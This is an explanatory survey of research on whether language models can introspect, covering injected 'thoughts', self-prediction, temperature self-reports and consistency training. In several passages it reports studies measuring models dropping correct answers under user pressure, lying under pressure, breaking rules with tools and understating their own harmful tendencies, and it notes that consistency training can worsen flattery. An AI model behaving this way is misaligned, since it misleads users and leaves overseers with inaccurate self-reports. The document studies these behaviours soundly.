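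### Telling thoughts from text and pictures

The bread pattern comes from activations recorded while a model was reading about bread, so injecting it might make a model treat the word "bread" as part of its input. To test this, Lindsey gave models an unrelated sentence and injected a concept while they read it. In one version of the prompt, the model had to say what word it was thinking about, and in another it had to copy out the sentence. A judge matched the answer about the thought to one of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. All the models scored well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The Opus models did much worse when the prompt left out the instruction "Answer immediately".

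A picture can make it harder for a model to distinguish a planted thought from something it sees. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) tested six models that process both images and text, asking each what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. With a blank grey image, Gemma 3 27B detected and named the injected concept, without claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials. It reported an injection in only 0.3% of trials without one. When the image showed an unrelated object, the 34.7% fell to 2.7%.

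Gemma claimed to see the injected object in 22.7% of blank images at the usual injection strength, and in 51% at twice that strength. Its low rate of false alarms also depended on the prompt's wording. After the wording was changed, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of ordinary pictures with no injection. Shown an apple, for instance, it reported a thought about temptation.

Models can also hold a concept in their activations on request. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and the aquarium pattern became stronger while it wrote. When Lindsey told it not to think about aquariums, the pattern was weaker but still slightly above normal. So a model could say "I was thinking about aquariums while I copied that" and be right, even though the copied sentence never mentions them. This doesn't support the Hangman host's claim, because the instruction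 had already put the word "aquariums" in the transcript.

### "I meant to say bread"

In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injected thoughts. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Opus 4.1 usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

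Lindsey then repeated the conversation and injected the bread pattern while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1 more often accepted "bread" as intended, and it made up reasons why the word had come to mind. Injecting a pattern for another word didn't have the same effect, nor did injecting the bread pattern after the planted reply. The effect was strongest in a layer just over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect here, so the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

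Normally a model's stored activations follow from the transcript, so it could judge the planted word by using the transcript to work out again what it would have said. The injection changes the stored activations but not the transcript, and the model's answer changes too. This suggests that the model compares the word with a record of what it was about to say.

"I meant to say bread" is still false, because the researcher wrote the word. The report is well grounded in an earlier state, but someone has tampered with that state. A man who checks his diary to see where he was last Tuesday makes the same kind of mistake if someone has forged the entry.

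### Detecting something without knowing what

When a model correctly names an injected concept, the injection may just have made that word more likely, as it would if the model were completing the sentence "I am thinking about". Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an injection without having access to its content. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. There were no false alarms in 80 control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 13.9% of the time at any layer.

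Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with only a vague sense of the concept would make near misses, such as guessing "sea" when the concept was "ocean". But they told the automatic grader to be extremely lenient, so it may have accepted some near misses as correct and not counted them as wrong guesses. That could make this evidence weaker than it looks.

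Three further experiments support their view. In the first, they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept word. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by up to 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection when Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in later layers. In the third, they measured how far into the reply each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, and correct ones 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. It looks as if Qwen says "apple" unless the injection has time to push it towards the right word.

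The results for Gemma 3 27B fit this less well. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked Gemma for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Under the same injection, it gave the exact concept word 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. So how often the push produces the word depends on the question. The push may still be the whole explanation, if asking about injected thoughts makes it more effective. A newer model, Qwen3.5-35B, showed no such advantage, naming the concept 6.0% of the time when asked about injected thoughts and 10.7% when asked for the first word that came to mind.

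*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) describes a two-stage mechanism behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B. Some components, called gates, push the model to answer "No" and are most active when nothing unusual is happening. A very large number of others, called evidence carriers, each respond to a change in a particular direction. When an injection activates enough evidence carriers, they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

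To test the gates, the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They measured naming separately by starting the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting the model finish. With the gates reset, correct naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Like the model that had only to complete "I am thinking about", this one had only to finish a sentence, and it often did so correctly even when it would not have said yes by itself.

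Both groups therefore find that a model can detect an injected concept without being able to name it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, likewise describes detection as far more reliable than identification. Detection still depends on which concept the researchers inject. In the experiments by Macar and colleagues, Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. A model may detect some concepts more readily than others and still be unable to say which one is present.

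Training has a large effect on detection. Before its later training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, training on good examples alone didn't bring false alarms down to about zero. They fell that far only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

The same later training seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusing requests, detection at a low strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single fixed pattern to add to the activations, which increased detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. So a model's "No, I don't detect anything" is weak evidence that its network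 hasn't registered an injection.

### A push towards "yes"

Lindsey found no sign that injections make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, but *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that they do in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Hahami and colleagues injected concepts while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected a thought there, and measured how far its preference moved from "no" towards "yes". After adjusting for the model's usual preference for "no", they got an accuracy of up to 97.3%, but this may partly reflect a general shift towards "yes" rather than detection.

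They then injected the same concepts and asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the setting that gave 97.3%, the injection moved the scores towards "yes" by 3.19 for the question about thoughts and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a push towards "yes". In a later paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) suggest that a model as large as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem.

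Lindsey's control could also have missed a modest push toward yes, because it counted answers rather than measuring scores. A model that is certain the answer to a factual question is no may still give that answer under a push strong enough to change its answer about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald used stranger questions, which a model might answer with less certainty. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. But at some layers it claimed an injected thought of its own clearly more often than it made any of these other claims, and Lederman and Mahowald base their argument on those layers.

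Asking a question that can't be answered "yes" avoids the problem. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked it to identify that sentence. It was right up to 88% of the time, where guessing would get 10%. It also picked the more strongly injected of two sentences up to 83% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. It could do both only when the injection was in the first few layers. So even in this small model, the answers depended on something besides a general push.

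### Finding the place

A push towards a word can't explain how models detect changes that have no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations at random in two ways. Dropout sets each number to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every number.

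The researchers tested eight open models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters, including the recent Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. When they disturbed one of two sentences, every model could identify which one at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. To check that the models weren't just drawn to the disturbed sentence, they also asked other questions, such as which sentence was about animals. With moderate disturbances, the models still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly.

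Identifying which kind of disturbance had occurred was much harder. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout", whichever had occurred. When the researchers offered it the words "masking" and "jitter" instead, it correctly chose "jitter" for the strongest noise 86.7% of the time. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved steadily as both disturbances got stronger. Fifty other pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", didn't produce the same pattern. This suggests that these two models connected the disturbance with the meaning of the words, though the researchers can't yet explain how.

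Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested both detecting and locating with one question. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens or at none, and asked the model to name the place or say "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't have learned anything from its own output. On average, Gemma 3 12B found the place 66% of the time and correctly said "none" in 88% of trials without an injection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 44% and 63%. These rates would be lower for concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 that the models located best in earlier trials.

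The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. One group of heads influenced whether the model named a place at all, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which place it named. In one test, the researchers gave the first group activations from an injection at one token and gave the later heads activations from an injection at a second token. The model named the second token in about 40% of trials and the first in less than 5%.

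Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much for yes-or-no detection in Gemma 3 27B. The difference may come from the tasks, because a model can't say where an injection was without carrying information from that place to its answer. But both groups found components that make the model answer negatively unless something suppresses or overrides them.

Singh and colleagues suggest that successes like these may be just generic anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

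Models also seem to become able to locate a disturbance earlier in training than they can answer yes or no. Fornasiere and colleagues found that OLMo 3.1 32B could locate disturbances before any of its later training, when its answers to the yes-or-no question were still no better than chance. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding that reliable yes-or-no detection comes with preference training.

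Rubin, Timmel and colleagues asked in November how hard the locating task is (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, 2026). They made an injection into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. They also trained a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training and place of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
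|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens, first layer | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, first layer | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, seventh layer | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the location was clear from the activations, but the model couldn't report it. By the end of its basic training, the model could report it, though moving the injection six layers later cut its accuracy by more than half. A poor score at one layer therefore doesn't show that a model can't do the task.

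The probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network whose weights were still random, so some information about the injection's location spreads through the network without any training. These injections were very large, at four times the typical size of the activations.

Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model may locate an injection by using information that is very easy to read, so its success is little evidence that it can report the rest of its computation. A model that can identify the disturbed sentence may still be unable to report why it decided that Carla took the key.

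## When a model predicts what it will do

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is about to offer it a choice between two imaginary holidays, a week by the sea or a week in the mountains, and asks which it will pick. It says it will pick the sea, and when she makes the offer, it does. A prediction comes early enough to affect the choice, unlike an explanation given afterwards.

The model may already have tended to pick the sea, and its prediction reflected that tendency. Or it may have had no leaning either way until it wrote "I will choose A", and then picked A because those words were in the transcript.

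To see how well the second route can work, suppose that the model picks A 50% of the time if nobody asks for a prediction. After writing "I will choose A" it picks A 90% of the time, and after writing "I will choose B" it picks B 90% of the time. It makes each prediction half the time. The share of its predictions that come true is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9

Now suppose the user asks for the prediction in one conversation and makes the offer in another. The prediction can't influence the choice, so the share is

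0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

The model's predictions were right 90% of the time without using any information about its own preferences. If a developer typed "I will choose A" into its reply, the model would still pick A 90% of the time.

The prediction is self-fulfilling, since it raises the chance of A by 40 percentage points, but it isn't self-verifying, because the model still picks the other holiday one time in ten. Even if the model always followed its prediction when given the choice, writing the prediction wouldn't make it true, because the choice comes later and the user might close the window first. Writing "I choose A" after the offer has been made does make the statement true, because writing it is how the model chooses.

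People's predictions can influence them too. Survey researchers know that asking people what they intend to do can change what they do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out that any test of self-prediction assumes that asking doesn't have this effect.

The prediction "I would choose A if you asked me in a new conversation" avoids the problem, because nothing the model writes in this conversation can affect its choice in the new one unless the system carries text between them. If such predictions are reliably right, something other than their influence on the choice must explain their accuracy.

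### Two separate conversations

Binder, Chua and colleagues tested such predictions in *Looking Inward* (2024). For example, a model might continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask what the second letter of its answer would be if it were given that phrase, and the correct prediction is "u". They asked about a property of the answer, rather than the answer itself, because the model could otherwise ignore the hypothetical and just continue the phrase. They also didn't let the model write out any reasoning before predicting.

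Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could improve like this by learning facts about itself from the examples, which another model could learn too. So Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same number of examples of the target's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

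Memorised facts don't easily explain two further results. The first is how well Llama predicted its own probabilities after training. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. Llama's predictions missed its true probabilities by an average of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 afterwards, compared with 21.3 for the outside predictor. Yet the training examples had shown only its most likely answers, not their probabilities.

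After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers also trained it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of predictions. This changed how it answered other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model would first work out that it would say "Fuji", then read off the "u". The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a character in their story. Self-simulation would explain this, because a whole review is too long to work out before writing the first word.

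If that is right, the model answers a question about its choice by making the choice, much as the woman in Evans's example answers a question about her belief by thinking about the war. The prediction depends on the tendency it describes, since a model with a different tendency would simulate a different answer. But the model need not inspect its preferences to make the prediction.

Llama was also no better than another model at predicting a behavior of its own that users might care about more. Models sometimes abandon an answer when a user asks, "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would do this, and GPT-4o learned to predict the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

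### The trouble with twins

A woman can usually predict what she'll choose for dinner better than a stranger can. But if her identical twin predicts it just as well, her advantage over the stranger may come from what the twins share. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this objection to Binder and colleagues. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and that alone may explain why each predicts itself better than the other can.

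They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. The models judged pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The researchers measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

Researchers also asked the model which of two sentences was better English. If the model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match a nearly identical model's probabilities.

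A model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, at no more than 0.25, and about as strongly with those of its close relatives. The correlation was significantly lower only with models from other families, by 0.03. After the researchers adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were, models' answers matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected. The results were similar when models chose the next word of a text, even in strings of random words, where there was no right answer for them all to agree on.

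The experiment doesn't rule out self-simulation. A model that simulated itself would also be simulating the nearly identical model, so it would predict both equally well. Lindsey similarly thinks that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour, while Song and colleagues deliberately used models without that training. The advantage may therefore be something that models can learn but don't normally have.

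### Models that had no practice

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage without any such practice. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predict a particular word in a reply before writing it;
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma the model will take after reasoning;
- identify which of several similarly worded questions produced a given reply;
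- write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of the model to guess.

The models couldn't reason in writing before making their predictions. On average, they predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021).

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The paper describes the outside score in one place as the average over all the other models, and in another as the average over only the best-scoring ones. Neither comparison adjusts for how similar the models are, so Song and colleagues' objection applies.

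The ethical dilemmas come closest to "I would choose the first option". Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. For each one, they recorded how often a model chose A after reasoning at length. In separate runs without reasoning, they asked it either to predict that choice or simply to choose. They compared the probabilities using a standard measure of the distance from p to q:

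KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a model chooses A 80% of the time after reasoning. Beforehand, it predicts that it will choose A 70% of the time, while its gut answer, given without reasoning, puts A at 40%. The distance from the actual choices (KL divergence, using natural logarithms) is about 0.03 for the prediction and 0.33 for the gut answer, so the prediction contains information that the gut answer doesn't.

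GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its gut answers were. But asking it to predict a careful decision may have made it think more carefully about the dilemma. The researchers' study of Qwen3-32B supports this. In one late layer, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they suggest led to a broader analysis. Similarly, a person who predicts what she'll decide after sleeping on it may do well because she has started to weigh both sides, not because she knows much about herself.

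Other comparisons between models also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) took models' explanations of their answers and swapped them for explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped a third model predict behaviour more accurately, even for Gemma 3 models, which had no private reasoning to draw on. But in *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour and the other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

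Researchers can also test self-prediction without asking for a prediction. In the "Second Chance Game", described in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a model sees a question it answered in an earlier conversation. Researchers tell it that its answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and ask for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and then avoid it, so it would fail if its prediction pulled it towards the predicted answer.

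Several models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that their earlier response had been lost. Most did better than chance on questions they had originally got wrong, and they tended to pick what had been their second choice, which suggests they weren't just choosing at random. GPT-4o picked its second choice in 73.1% of its changes on one set of questions and 43.5% on another. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 became less certain of their answers during the game, so they may have succeeded by making their choices more erratic. According to the report, the success was limited, and most of the models may have used some strategy other than predicting themselves.

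### "I usually choose the first option"

A user may care more about how a model generally behaves than about one choice. Blandfort and Pawar studied this general behaviour in September 2026, using twelve model versions from six companies. Their nine tests measured behaviour such as giving in to a user, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In one test, they recorded how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user disagreed, in each school and university subject. The model then had to predict these rates.

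The table shows how well different kinds of prediction matched the order of a model's actual rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own past results | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from the same questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
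| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information improved the models' predictions, but a model asked about AI agents in general predicted its own behaviour about as well as when asked about itself. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing how AI assistants usually behave.

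The word "you" did change the answers on tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour. On those tests, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Many predicted that they would never give in to a user.

On some tests, there was little to know about one model that wasn't also true of the others. Nearly all models did worse on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation in their scores was specific to one model. On tests of rule-breaking with tools, that share was as high as 97%. The drawback of these tests is that the model could see only the start of a long interaction when it made its prediction.

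Newer and larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave. This improved their predictions of other models as much as their predictions of themselves, so they showed no clear gain in self-knowledge.

These findings don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the earlier training, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that a model computes its answer to a single prompt in its activations, where training can connect the answer to a report, but that no single run of the network computes how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Someone could test this by looking for such rates in a model's activations.

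Self-simulation would explain most of the pattern. It should help a model predict its own short answers better than an unfamiliar model can, but not better than a nearly identical one, and it should help little with predicting long replies or overall rates. It can't easily explain why Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted each other so well in *Would this change your answer?*, since they come from different families. Perhaps the behaviour in that study was too complicated for such small models to simulate, so both relied on what they had learned from examples.

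A model trained to predict itself may have some special ability to predict which of two holidays it would choose. There is much less reason to think it can report that it usually chooses the first option. Random preferences taught in training, like those in the Macbeth experiment, may be an exception.

### "My temperature is high"

Models can also report their own settings. Writing "My temperature is high" doesn't make it true, because the developer or user sets the temperature outside the network. The model has to find out what the temperature is, and it may not be able to.

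Comsa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. In one of the two cases they judge by this definition, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, claiming to have read the poem aloud several times. It had no way of doing that, and they dismiss the description as an imitation of human writers.

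In the other case, Gemini judged its temperature by the style of its own text, so a causal chain connected the setting to the report. Comsa and Shanahan call this a minimal example of introspection. They note that on some theories, people similarly know their own minds by interpreting themselves as they would anyone else.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example. A researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly says that he has a fever. His fever caused the reading, and the reading caused his report, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

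They also showed how easily the method goes wrong. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge their own temperature. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature.

In a second experiment, a model that judged the temperature of its own sentence did no better than a different model that read the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than guessing. The tie shows that these models had no useful access to their temperature, but it is weaker evidence about a model that could do the task.

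A model does have one possible advantage in inferring its own temperature. Temperature affects only how the next word is drawn, not the model's scores for it. But when the model rereads its text, it could in principle compare the drawn words with the scores it would have given them. Many low-scoring words suggest a high temperature. A reader with only the text would have to guess those scores, although a nearly identical model could estimate them well. Song and colleagues found no sign that the models were making this comparison.

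They propose a stricter definition, under which introspection must give a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, set a similar condition for what they call strict privileged access. The model must be able to use its internal states to recover information that someone who sees only its input and output can't reliably recover.

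Under the definition that limits computation, a report can stop counting as introspection even though the model hasn't changed, which is odd. Suppose a model reports an internal state that only a probe requiring a lot of computation could otherwise detect. If someone invents a probe that requires little, the model's report no longer counts. Still, the amount of computation matters to a user who is deciding whether to ask the model about itself or to ask another model to read its text.

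Privileged access is also separate from self-verification. A model's statement "I am thinking of the number 36" is guaranteed in the weak sense, but any reader can also tell which number the model has in mind. The prediction "I would say Fuji" is not guaranteed, though the model may have a better way than anyone else of knowing what it would say.

### Training the words and the behaviour to agree

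Developers could make self-predictions more accurate by training models to be consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose this as a general aim. Current training mostly grades each answer separately, so it can miss a conflict between what a model says about itself in one conversation and what it does in another. They would grade the two together, using a function φ that could be as simple as

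φ = 0 if the statement and the behaviour agree, and −1 if they don't

and train the model to make the average of φ as high as possible.

Suppose a model always says it would choose A, but in new conversations it chooses A only 40% of the time. Training could change what the model says, so that it reports choosing A about 40% of the time, which Pres and colleagues call self-description. Or training could change what the model does, so that it always chooses A, which they call self-alignment.

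If training changes the model's behaviour to match its prediction, "I would choose A" becomes true by design. The statement helps make itself true, as it did when it was in the transcript, but now the effect works through the weights and lasts into new conversations. The prediction is still at most self-fulfilling, not self-verifying, because training can fail on an unfamiliar offer and later training can undo it.

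The result could be a kind of self-knowledge. A woman who keeps her resolutions and decides to cycle to work from Monday doesn't need to study her past behaviour to know that she will. On Moran's view, she speaks with authority because she has made up her mind. A model whose statements reliably governed its later choices would have something similar. But in self-alignment training, the developers decide that the behaviour should follow the statement, and the model may have produced the original "I would choose A" at random.

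Whether the statement now depends on the tendency matters more than how the two came to agree. Someone who loves the sea because her parents took her there every summer can still know that she loves it. To test for this dependence, researchers could change the model's behaviour again without training its statements, as Binder and colleagues did using Claude's answers, and see whether its statements changed too.

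A model can also be consistent without being useful. One that predicts it will always choose the first option, and then does so whatever the options are, gets a perfect score. Pres and colleagues warn about solutions of this kind, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency training with training for helpfulness, or limiting how far consistency training can change the model. They also acknowledge evidence that consistency training can make flattery worse. If a model predicts that it would tell users what they want to hear, training its behaviour to match would reinforce the flattery.

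Developers may not be able to change a model's statements without changing its behaviour, because the same weights produce both. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how they would answer questionnaires about their own traits, and the training also shifted their answers. Llama's answers shifted about five times as far as Gemma's, so its predictions partly described Llama as it was before the training.

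The shift can also make a model look more self-aware than it is, by making its behaviour easier for anyone to predict. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after this training. But a prediction based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them, so part of the 0.41 gain does not reflect better self-knowledge.

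## How to test self-reports that could make themselves true

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can report what it has in mind. She gives it four options and asks which one it is considering. It writes "I am considering option B", and when she inspects its activations, she finds a pattern for B. She repeats this a thousand times with different options, and the model is right every time. But if "considering" means only having an option in mind, writing the report is enough to make it true, as with the report about the number 36. A model that wrote a random letter would also be right every time, so the perfect score isn't evidence of introspection.

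### Before and after the report

The researcher needs to distinguish between two states. Before the report, the model may already have B in mind when it begins to answer. After the report, it may have B in mind because it has just written "B".

P(S* | R) = 1

whether or not S was present. Introspection concerns S, and the report's evidence about S depends on two other probabilities:

P(S | R) / P(not S | R) = [P(R | S) / P(R | not S)] × [P(S) / P(not S)]

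The last fraction is the odds of S before anyone reads the report. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, is how often the model gives the report when S is present divided by how often it does so when S is absent.

Suppose the model has option B in mind beforehand (S) in 400 of 1,000 runs, and writes "I am considering option B" 30% of the time whether or not S is present. It then gives the report in 120 of those 400 runs and in 180 of the other 600. All 300 reports are true of S*, but S was present for only 120 of them, or 40%, the same share the researcher would have guessed without reading any reports. The likelihood ratio is 30%/30%, or 1.

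If a model detects a planted thought in 20% of the runs that contain one and raises a false alarm in 1% of the runs that don't, the ratio of the two rates is 20. If 5% of 10,000 runs contain a planted thought, the model correctly reports 100 of the 500 and raises a false alarm in 95 of the other 9,500, so only 100 of its 195 positive reports, or about 51%, are true. If half the runs contained a planted thought, as in Lindsey's experiment, about 95% of the positive reports would be true.

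The false-alarm rate matters a lot when planted thoughts are rare. If it were 3%, which Lindsey's control trials can't rule out, only 26% of the positive reports in the example would be true. The researcher would learn little when the model reported nothing, since about 4% of those runs would still contain a planted thought.

### Cues in the text

A high ratio doesn't show that a model has examined its own state, because the model may be able to infer the state from the text. Singh and colleagues found this problem in experiments where models predict labels based on their own activations.

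In a 2025 study, Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short accounts of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They sorted the accounts into two groups by how far the model's activations pointed in a chosen direction. The model then saw some accounts with their group labels and had to label new ones. Since the labels came from the model's activations, labeling new accounts correctly seemed to require access to those activations.

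But one of the directions came from a probe trained to recognise wrongdoing, so the model could label an account just by judging whether the action was wrong. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on shuffled right-and-wrong labels, whose direction no longer matched the meaning of the accounts. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

Ji-An and colleagues had also used the directions in which the activations varied most. To test these directions, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the network's layers process it. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

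They found the same thing in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model might read that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers used its activations to measure how strongly it favoured Paris and how strongly it favoured Rome, and divided each measure into three levels. Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the representations of "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, compared with 57% and 50% for the classifier.

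The classifiers show only that the text contains enough information, not that the models relied on it. Still, an experiment meant to demonstrate access to activations has to rule out the text. The shuffled labels are also a harsh test, because a model might have access to some of its states without being able to report a direction that means nothing to it. People can similarly report a headache even though they can't report the average activity of an arbitrary set of neurons.

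### A planted thought or a suggestive prompt

Reading the text can't reveal a thought that a researcher has planted in a model's activations. But Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's experiment, every planted thought also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that detects only that something is unusual scores the same as one that detects the interference itself.

They therefore added "gaslight" trials, which leave the activations unaltered but use a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had, they detected some of the real injections and rarely reported one on ordinary trials. But they also reported injected thoughts on gaslight trials.

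The researchers then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama did little better than guessing and favoured the answer about injected thoughts, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Lindsey's result also largely held for Gemma 3 27B when it had two answers to choose from, but not when it had three.

This failure is hard to interpret, because a model with no introspection could have identified those trials by reading the gaslighting sentence in the prompt. The models may have misunderstood the three answers or preferred one of them, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some did prefer one. They also accept that a model could monitor what is in its state without knowing how it got there. Still, the two-answer results don't show that the models detected interference with their activations in particular.

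### Why behaviour may not be enough

Passing the three-answer test wouldn't be enough for Singh and colleagues, who are interested in introspection in a strong sense, where one part of the network represents a fact about another part. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large might be very accurate, and its output would depend on the activations. But it would work like the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes without representing the temperature to anything.

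Privileged access to a state would not be enough either. A model that predicts its answer by simulating it uses internal information that an outsider may lack, but it could do this without representing anything about its own processing.

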